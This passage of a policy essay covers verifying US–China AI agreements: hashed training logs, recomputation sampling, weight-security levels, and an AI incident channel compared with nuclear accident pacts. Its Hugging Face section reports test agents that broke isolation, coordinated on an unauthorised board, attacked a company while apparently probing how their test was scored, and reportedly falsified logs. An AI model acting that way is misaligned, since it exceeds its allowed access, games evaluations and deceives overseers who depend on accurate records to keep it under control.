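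The developer can instead hand over a cryptographic hash of each entry. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always produces the same string, and changing a single character produces a completely different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to find two files with the same string. An inspector could still guess the contents of a simple entry and test the guess by hashing it, so the developer adds a long random number to each entry before computing its hash.

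The developer sends the inspectors hashes of its log entries during the training run and keeps the log itself. If it later changes an entry, the new version will not match the hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment. A match shows that the developer has not altered the entry since sending the hash, but the entry could have been false from the start.

### Recomputing random samples

Inspectors can test the entries by having parts of the training rerun. Training goes step by step, so a second computer can load the weights saved at the start of a segment, run the same code on the same data, and check whether the resulting weights match those saved at the end.

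The inspectors choose the segments at random, and only after they have received the hashes. Suppose 1% of the segments are false. The chance that 300 independent samples all miss them is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, the inspectors have about a 26% chance of catching one with 300 samples, and need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance.

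One per cent of a run of 10^26 operations is 10^24, which is still a substantial training run. A country that wanted to hide a full run of 10^26 would more likely disguise it as ordinary work spread across all its clusters. The 3.2 million chips in the earlier example could perform about 4 × 10^28 operations in a year, so the secret run would take up 0.25% of their time. With 300 samples from the whole country's logs, inspectors would have about a 53% chance of finding a false segment, and they would need about 1,200 samples to reach 95%. They would also need logs from every large cluster, including those that never trained a declared model, so an agreement that covers only the largest runs may still require records of almost all other work.

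The amount of computation a checker must repeat depends on the length of the segments. A 90-day run contains 12,960 ten-minute segments, and repeating 300 of them would take 1,000 chips about 67 days. Repeating 300 one-minute segments would take the same chips about a week, but the developer would have to save the weights ten times as often. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, saving a copy every minute would fill about 260 petabytes, compared with 26 for a copy every ten minutes.

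Inspectors have to do much of this checking during the training run. Daley points out that detecting a violation only after the developer has trained and copied the model gives inspectors information but no warning. Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around the time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that nobody can predict jumps in AI ability well enough to schedule AI inspections the same way.

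### What the samples take for granted

The test gives a clear result only if the second computer gets exactly the same answer as the first. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. If a machine keeps three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thousands of chips working together may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences can grow over many steps.

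Developers can fix the order, though this may slow training. Inspectors could instead accept answers that are nearly the same, but a loose limit leaves room for cheating and a strict one causes false alarms. If 1% of honest segments failed, an honest developer would have about three failures in a sample of 300. The two governments would need to agree beforehand on how to handle such failures, as they would for a genuine warhead that fails its test.

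The log also has to be complete, because every segment in it could be accurate while the chips were also used for undeclared work. Inspectors therefore need to add up the time the declared work should have taken and compare it with the time the chips were available. If 3% of the 32,000-chip cluster's time over 90 days were unexplained, the chips could have performed 3 × 10^24 operations in that time. Some of the gap would have innocent causes, such as repairs.

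Busy chips use more electricity, so a power meter might help inspectors check for hidden work. But different programs can draw similar amounts of power, so inspectors may not be able to tell from a reading alone what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could make such readings hard to interpret, though they think the method might work if the host gave inspectors temporary access to its code. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) covers the limits of power measurement. Re-running the declared work should help by giving inspectors a better idea of how much power it ought to have used.

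### A data centre that both sides trust

The developer has to bring its real weights to the computer that does the recomputation, so it matters who owns that computer. As with information barriers for warheads, the inspectors may suspect that the host has rigged its machine, and the host may suspect that the inspectors' machine keeps a copy of the weights.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The host brings the log there, and the hashes show whether it is the log the host committed to during training. A computer at the centre runs code that both sides have read and releases only the agreed result. This can also protect the inspectors' secrets, such as the questions in a test of whether a model could help make biological weapons. Those questions may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who saw them in advance could train the model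 to pass.

Part of this technology already exists, though nobody has yet run a neutral data centre for two rival powers. Some AI chips offer confidential computing, which lets approved code work on data while keeping the data hidden from the machine's owner. Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, with the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which the parties inspected the code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break it.

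*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) aims to avoid needing a computer that both sides trust. Devices on the cluster's network cables would record evidence of what the cluster did. The host and the inspectors would each supply a computer, and both computers would recompute the same samples so that the answers could be compared. If the host had rigged its own machine, the inspectors' machine would give a different answer. The host's weights would still pass through the inspectors' equipment, so the plan also includes cutting the machines off from outside networks, watching them, and wiping their memory afterwards. The host would need to be confident that the wiping worked.

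### How the main proposals differ

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to expose a violation without the others. If every layer had an independent 50% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 98% with all six layers and 88% with only the three that rely on people.

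Only the human layers could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They drew on 18 expert interviews and describe plausible solutions to every problem they found, but many of these solutions are still only proposals.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assumed difficult conditions: developers can train models across many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, armies and spies use AI for secret work, and treaties cover even that work. They still concluded that states could verify rules on data centres after about five years of serious effort, though not today. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where inspectors would have to examine the mobile devices that armies most want to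 keep secret.

Scher and Thiergart are more willing to send in inspectors when the technology is missing. Although most of the methods they describe would need years of research, they argue that physical access can often replace advanced devices. Their approach could therefore start sooner, but inspectors would see more.

Flexible hardware guarantees would allow much of the checking to happen without on-site inspectors. A secure processor beside each AI chip would monitor the data going in and out and block any computation that broke the rules, such as a training run above the limit. If someone tampered with the processor, it would disable the chip. The participating states could update the rules only if enough of them approved. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want to publish the whole design so that every party can examine it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one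 version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

A device that can block a rival's chips resembles the secret "kill switch" that Pakistanis feared in American nuclear locks. Open designs and shared control reduce the danger, but a government would still have to be sure that the processors in its data centres matched the published design. It might also worry about losing its computing power during a crisis because other states had voted to change the rules.

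| Proposal | What it needs | What inspectors would learn | What it cannot yet do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' six layers | Secure chips, monitoring devices and protected informants | Whether the evidence fits the declared work, and whatever informants reveal | Stop a determined state from evading the technical layers |
| Harack and colleagues | Special monitoring hardware and a jointly checked data centre | Agreed test results | Check rules on data centres today |
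| Scher and Thiergart | Inspectors on site, and later secure chips | Numbers of chips and, in some versions, code or patterns of activity | Replace physical access with technology |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | A tamper-resistant processor beside each chip | Ideally, only that the chip obeyed the rules | Operate at the scale of a treaty |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Where chips are and how people use them, plus evidence about research | Win enough political support |

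### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty in the table, by Scher and colleagues, goes much further than Daley's example. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold used so far, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing AI systems, including some whose training exceeded the ceiling, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations.

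The treaty would bar anyone from keeping a cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations but almost five years to reach 10^24. A single cluster of that size is therefore nearly useless for a banned run, but twenty working together could finish one in 90 days, so the treaty also has to locate and track the chips.

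Developers could make models more capable by improving the algorithms instead of using more computing power, so the draft also restricts some research. Those restrictions would be much harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that such research needs relatively few chips and leaves little else to observe. Inspectors could read published papers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, but that would mainly catch people who weren't trying to hide their work.

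Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, cost the industry money, end America's lead and risk leaking secrets. They still prefer it to racing towards superintelligence, which they think would probably lead to human extinction. A reader who thinks extinction much less likely could reasonably prefer a narrower agreement such as Daley's, which would be easier to accept but would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

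### How much a short answer gives away

Even a narrow result can reveal some private information, and *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) gives one way to measure how much. In its design, an AI system examines private files inside a protected computer and answers an auditor's questions about them. A limit on the questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, so extracting it at that rate would take 200 billion sessions.

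But a developer's most valuable secret may be a training method that fits in a sentence or two, which could take only a few hundred bits to convey. The limit therefore protects the weights much better than the ideas behind them. The prototype checked material from academic conferences, and in one version users also had to trust an outside AI company with some of the data.

Daley mentions other recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. He cautions that success in separate tasks doesn't show that a whole system of checks would protect secrets from a hostile state, which could combine many individually harmless answers with what its spies already know.

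A zero-knowledge proof would in principle show that the developer had followed the rule and reveal nothing else. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) note that enforcement of compute thresholds now relies on developers' own reports, and argue that zero-knowledge proofs could work for the largest training runs. A year earlier, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse wrote that such proofs required too much computing for all but narrow uses in AI.

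### Whether training compute remains a useful warning

Better algorithms make any fixed threshold less useful. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^25, and its developer could train it on 4,000 chips without declaring anything. The two countries could delay this problem by lowering the threshold each year, but they would have to monitor many more organisations, and the runs would become harder to detect.

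Developers can also improve a model after training by letting it compute for longer before it answers. Daley accepts that this can add abilities without a new training run, and treats training compute as a warning sign that will need replacing. Baker and colleagues' layers are meant to cover both the training and the large-scale use of models. But a training run ends after a few months, while a company may serve customers all year, and monitoring that work would expose far more private data. Monitoring would also fail if someone stole the weights and ran a copy elsewhere.

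A developer might avoid attention by spreading a run over several sites. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each could together match the 32,000-chip cluster, and each would need only about 7 megawatts. This would make satellites less useful, but counting chips would work as well as before because the run would still need as many of them.

Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside and slow ones to the outside. A page of text needs only a few kilobytes, so such a group could still answer users' questions. Groups training a large model together have to exchange updates to its weights. Sending 2 terabytes over a link of one gigabit a second takes about four and a half hours, and a run may need many thousands of such exchanges. Researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so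 the limit might have to tighten over time. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers lists one on how far this kind of training threatens controls on compute.

### Why the leader might refuse

A state that expects to win the race has little reason to warn its rival. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse recall that when Vice-President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Verification could address his doubt about China, but it could not help if Washington or Beijing believed that a short lead would bring lasting dominance.

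Daley replies that neither government may be sure of that. If both expect to keep developing AI, and a surprise by one would force the other into an expensive emergency effort, each may gain more from receiving warnings than it loses by giving them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If they are right, the United States cannot safely rely on its lead. But six months could seem long enough to a government that expected AI to start improving itself quickly.

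### How demands for access can feed on themselves

Daley worries most that these problems make one another worse. Suppose the United States and China have agreed to exchange daily figures on power use at their large clusters. Chinese officials notice that the figures show how often China's computers break down and how quickly China could switch them to military work, so they start sending only monthly totals. American analysts become less certain that China is complying. Members of Congress who dislike the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more inspections, which would reveal even more about China's computers.

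Better AI could speed up the cycle. Software that finds a hidden training run in a stream of data may also find other secrets in it, and a government has to consider what its rival could learn years later from data the rival has kept. Daley argues that a better monitoring system could therefore make agreement less likely.

Nobody has tried such an agreement, so this is a prediction, but earlier cases support parts of it. American politicians demanded more inspections than Khrushchev would allow, and Saddam Hussein resisted visits that might have helped his enemies find him. But the sensor at the Soviet missile factory let the Americans check for banned missiles while exposing less than their first proposal would have. Doing the same for AI depends largely on whether engineers can measure compliance without collecting much other information.

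Daley calls this property filterability. The host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, without relying on their promises. He also wants independent teams to test claims about possible cheating and publish the results while keeping sensitive details secret, so that opponents can't block an agreement just by imagining another way to cheat. The two countries' scientists could begin joint tests before any treaty exists. An international group of seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban but took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

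### Threatening sabotage instead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state raced for dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, attacking data centres. A state that expected this would have less reason to try. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

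The threat requires neither a treaty nor the leading state's consent, so it is still available if that state refuses inspections. But a government still has to detect when its rival is making such a dash, without access to the rival's logs or chips. National intelligence can reveal large investments in computers and power stations, though it is much less reliable at showing what the computers are doing.

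Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack would be unmistakable, while an attempt to gain dominance through AI might look like ordinary commercial progress until it had nearly succeeded. A state would have to decide on sabotage before it could be sure what its rival was doing, and a mistake could start a conflict between nuclear powers. Sabotage might also fail if the developer kept copies of the model elsewhere. Fear of sabotage would encourage states to hide their computers and spread them over many sites, which would make any later agreement harder to check.

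The two approaches can overlap. MIRI's draft treaty would allow its members to disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions and other pressure failed. In May 2026 the Center for AI Safety co-hosted the *AViD Workshop 2026*, a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how to verify AI development. A leading state that feared sabotage would have a new reason to declare its training runs, because a rival that could check them would be less likely to attack one by mistake.

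## Guarding AI models and warning a rival of an accident

A government can learn what its rival is building by checking the rival's AI training. Once a model exists, its developer still has to stop thieves from copying it and keep it from doing damage on other people's computers. If either effort fails, the harm may reach other countries, whose governments would want an early warning.

### Why nobody can see that a model is missing

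Counting a stockpile can reveal that a warhead is missing, but counting files won't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Counting vials might also miss the theft of a virus, since a thief could take a drop and leave the rest, but the thief would still have to enter the building and keep the sample alive. A thief can copy weights from another continent, and the copy works as well as the original.

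Police who find stolen plutonium can weigh it and check the records to see whether any is still missing. If they find a stolen AI model's weights, they can't know whether the thief has made another copy, and the developer can't disable a stolen copy the way a bank cancels a card.

Running a copy also takes far less equipment than training a model. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example fills 2 terabytes. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so 25 of them, costing roughly $780,000, could store it. In practice the thief would need a few more, but far fewer than the 32,000 that might reveal a large training run.

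A rival can get part of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means asking the model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. The Los Angeles Times reported that an April 2026 memo from the White House science office accused Chinese actors of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it. Other developers, including China's DeepSeek, publish the weights of some models, so those weights can no longer be guarded.

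### Five levels of protection

The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) provides the usual scale for the security of weights. Each of the scale's five levels describes the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker the developer could probably stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
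| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang, or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's spies, in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues identified about 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. They recommended keeping all copies on a few well-guarded systems and giving fewer people access. They thought that no company could yet achieve level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from government security agencies.

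The companies' own descriptions suggest that they aim lower. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures were meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups, but not sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company. This is roughly level 3, though the protection against insiders falls below that level.

One of Anthropic's measures was a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes would take 23 days, giving the security team time to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need about six days.

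Public evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect, and no independent assessment seems to place a leading developer at level 4. A company's stated aims are also weak evidence that its staff follow the rules. At a Russian nuclear site, for example, US auditors photographed an unattended open gate, a lapse they could not have found by reading written policies.

### What a government could show its rival

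Suppose the United States wanted to reassure China that American models were safe from theft. If it announced that its developers had reached level 3, Chinese intelligence would learn that a serious operation to steal the models would probably succeed. Publishing a redacted inspection report works for smallpox partly because each host country already has the virus, whereas the state asking for reassurance about AI models may also be the one most likely to steal them.

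Some facts are safer to share. A developer could disclose how many full copies of the weights exist without saying where they are, or confirm that two people must approve each new copy. An assessor could answer an agreed list of yes-or-no questions about such facts, although a "no" would still help a spy, and the assessor would become a target.

The two countries could also build a test centre with the same design as a real one, put a worthless file inside and let each other's experts try to steal it. The Americans and Russians did something similar with alarms at a centre near Moscow. But the visiting experts would probably keep their best methods secret, so a failed attack would prove little. If they did steal the file, they would also learn how to attack the real site.

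Governments may not want their rivals to be perfectly secure. The United States would like Chinese AI laboratories to be safe from criminals, but American spies may be its main source of warning about what those laboratories are doing, and helping China reach level 5 would shut them out. This was less of a problem when the United States helped secure Russian nuclear sites, because it did not rely on stealing Russian warheads to learn about them.

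General advice is the easiest thing to exchange. For instance, American specialists could explain how to split an access key among several people and leave Chinese engineers to build the system. But the Americans would be unable to check that system, as with the coded locks for Pakistan.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software and often the internet. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents built with models from the American developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for users around the world. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to conduct cyberattacks.

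Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report and more than six weeks after the attack began. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored rather than steal the answers.

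The agents also tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs, according to Reuters, as cited by the American broadcaster VOA. Because hundreds of attackers had coordinated and concealed their actions, investigators who saw only the damage could easily have mistaken it for a planned operation by a hostile state. Only internal records showed that the cause was a test that had gone wrong.

VOA reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Hugging Face is based in the United States, so the Australian case shows more clearly how one developer's failure can affect another country. Australia is an American ally and has many ways to ask Washington what happened. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had fewer people to ask and more reason to suspect an attack.

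Neither case was a catastrophe, and agents can do this kind of damage without anyone stealing the weights. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents, and a delay like that is a problem for any plan that depends on quick warnings.

### From Geneva to Washington

The United States and China had begun talking about AI accidents before these incidents. At a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold formal talks, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to U.S. export controls on technology. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

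The White House and the State Department led the American delegation and focused on security, while China seemed to see the talks largely as a way to steady its wider relationship with the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached when it was written. The commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons, though people sometimes describe it as keeping AI out of nuclear command altogether. A state could honour the commitment while using AI to analyse warnings of an attack, and a false warning might still persuade a human leader to fire. The Lima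 statement also had no means of verification.

The Geneva talks lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the new administration at first showed little interest in reviving them. That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that officials and companies feared could break into government, bank and hospital computers.

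Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments. By July officials were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that at that meeting, in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. He made the proposal to Vice Premier He Lifeng, his counterpart in the two countries' trade talks.

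### What the two governments have agreed

The White House announced the agreement on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit, and China published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both. They contain three points:

- a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI
- another exchange in November (China) or by November (the United States)
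- a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents

The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference probably matters little by itself, but neither text defines an incident, requires anyone to report one, or mentions inspections.

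Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reported that, according to China's commerce ministry, the first session of the dialogue had already taken place during the September trade talks. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported that the Chinese and US armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If an AI accident affected weapons, officials would need to know which of the two channels to use.

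In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. He described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, and warned against illusions about the differences between them. His speech shows what Washington wanted from the next meeting, but it did not bind China.

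Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel or report a new session of the dialogue. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV reported on the meeting.

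On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). This was a change of tone from before the September summit, when he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported.

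Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in China that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without written terms, neither government can hold the other to the commitment, and military officers would not know which decisions it covers.

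Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Published rules for the channel would be better evidence of progress than another general promise.

### Chips and warnings in the same negotiation

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to NDTV, the commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, with the two countries' trade truce due to expire on 10 January 2027. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none.

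These disputes threaten the incident channel because the same officials handle trade and AI. That gives the AI talks powerful sponsors, but it lets either side withhold cooperation on safety to win concessions on chips. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular exchanges between technical experts, separate from talks on export controls and without bargaining.

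Separation would be harder for China to accept. Its officials brought up export controls in Geneva because they saw American safety proposals as part of the same effort to hold China back. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. A state that is behind may also question why it should discuss the dangers of a race that its rival is trying to win. Trump has given Chinese officials grounds for suspicion. VietNamNet reports that after the September summit he ruled out sharing American advances because the United States was so far ahead.

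Some Americans are sceptical too. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, questions Chinese claims that the country is not interested in the most advanced AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, according to VOA. He thinks cooperation is harder because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks.

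His last point suggests that the rivals could keep the channel open if they limit what they share through it. A notice that agents have escaped from a test does not help the other side build a better model.

### Who would send a warning, and about what

VietNamNet noted in September that neither government had explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has said the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Officials on duty would need something more exact than these topics for discussion.

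Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack shutting down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished research accidents from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

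The 2026 attack on Hugging Face might meet Triolo's test, because the agents entered a company's systems without permission in one of the two countries, but it would probably not meet Chan's. The breach in Australia the same year would meet neither if the test covers only American and Chinese systems, although the next victim could be Chinese. A low threshold would produce many notices about minor failures, and officials might stop reading them carefully. With a high threshold, officials would have to wait for serious harm before sending a warning, when an earlier one might have prevented it.

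A government also can't report what its companies have not told it. Triolo points out that both countries would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and technical staff to assess the reports. Companies have reasons to delay, because a report may bring lawsuits and restrictions. In July the developer didn't know for days that it had anything to report. Perhaps the rules should let a company send a short first notice before it is certain of the cause, and correct it later.

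That first notice could contain the time of the incident, the kind of systems affected, whether the incident is continuing, and a person to call. The receiving government might also need technical traces to find agents in its own networks. These are more sensitive because they can also reveal how the agents got in. The sender could fix the weakness before sharing the traces, but the recipient would then have less time to protect itself.

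None of this requires anyone to hand over a model. The Chinese security scholar Liu Chong has rightly argued that the two countries can share terms for describing risks without sharing model parameters (weights), just as doctors in two countries can both report cholera without exchanging samples. The secrets in the details of a particular accident are harder to protect, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense times will depend on how well both sides protect them.

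### Two earlier promises to give warning

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents on 30 September 1971, when each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The state whose weapon is involved must try to make it harmless. Each side must also notify the other immediately if warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something interferes with those systems, and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Any missile launch that will go beyond a state's own territory towards the other must be announced in advance.

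A government has to give notice of an accident only if the accident creates a danger of war, and each government judges for itself whether the danger is great enough. A serious accident, such as a fire in a weapons store, might not require a notice.

This gap mattered in November 1979, when data from a training exercise made American computers show a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers realised within minutes that the alarm was false. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter about the danger several days later, after the press had reported the alarm. American officials could argue that no weapon had been close to detonating, but Soviet leaders had apparently learned from newspapers about the kind of error the agreement was meant to make less dangerous.

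A case from October 1986 was more encouraging. After an explosion on a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic, Mikhail Gorbachev told President Reagan within about a day that there was no danger of an accidental launch or a nuclear explosion. The submarine, which later sank, was in waters where the US Navy was likely to notice it, so Moscow had little to gain from silence.

Gorbachev's government had been much slower that April, after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine early on the 26th. Workers at a Swedish nuclear power station detected the fallout on 28 April, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later.

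The Convention covers accidents at reactors and other nuclear sites if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. The state that had the accident must notify the IAEA and any countries that may be affected "forthwith". It must first give the time, place and nature of the accident. It must then give further information, such as the likely cause, the weather and its protective measures. Each member names a contact that can receive messages at any hour.

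Japan informed the IAEA of the Fukushima accident in 2011 on the day it happened, when the whole world could see the tsunami that had caused it. The Convention worked less well in the autumn of 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Masson and colleagues (2019) traced it to the southern Urals and identified the Mayak nuclear complex as the likely source, but Russia denied responsibility. The amounts in Europe were too small to harm health, so even a state responsible for the release could have claimed that it had no duty to report it.

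The Convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons. States may do so voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers said in 1986 that they would.

| | 1971 agreement | 1986 Convention | 2026 AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires a warning | An incident that could lead to nuclear war | A release that could affect another country's safety | Not yet defined |
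| Who gets it | The other superpower | States at risk and the IAEA | The other government |
| What it contains | No detailed list | Time, place, nature and later details | Not yet defined |
| Independent evidence | Each side's satellites and radar | Radiation detectors in many countries | Traces on victims' computers |
| Main loophole | The holder judges the danger of war | The state judges whether the effects are significant | No published duty to warn |

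Both older agreements let the state that has the accident judge whether to warn others, and neither allows inspectors in to check. Other states have relied heavily on evidence they can detect from outside. Fallout reached Sweden regardless of what Moscow said, and radar can detect a missile launch. An AI agent that attacks foreign computers may leave traces on them, but a stolen copy of a model emits no signal that other states could detect. If a criminal gang stole a Chinese model and hid it, Washington might not be able to learn of the theft unless Beijing disclosed it.

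### Whether a rival would believe the warning

A government that reports an accident admits that its developers lost control of something dangerous, and perhaps that others could attack them in the same way. The Soviet Union kept the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk secret partly because it feared such exposure. The rival might also use the admission to demand restrictions, or treat the message as a lie.

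Suppose Chinese officials find American AI agents in a hospital network and think there is a 20% chance that the US government sent them on purpose. The US government says it was an accident. It would say so after 90% of real accidents, but also after 80% of deliberate attacks, because the claim is easy to make, so the statement lowers the Chinese estimate only from 20% to about 18%.

A warning is much more convincing if it arrives before China has noticed anything, because an attacker who sent one would lose the advantage of surprise. If Washington would send an early warning in half of all accidents but only 5% of attacks, receiving one would lower China's estimate of the probability of an attack to about 2%. Receiving no early warning would raise it to about 32%.

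These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a risk of setting up the channel. Once each side expects early warnings, silence looks suspicious, even when the other government doesn't know what has happened. In the first days after the Hugging Face attack, an American official could honestly have said only that nobody knew who was responsible. Unless companies detect such failures faster, governments will often have to rely on explanations given after the damage is done.

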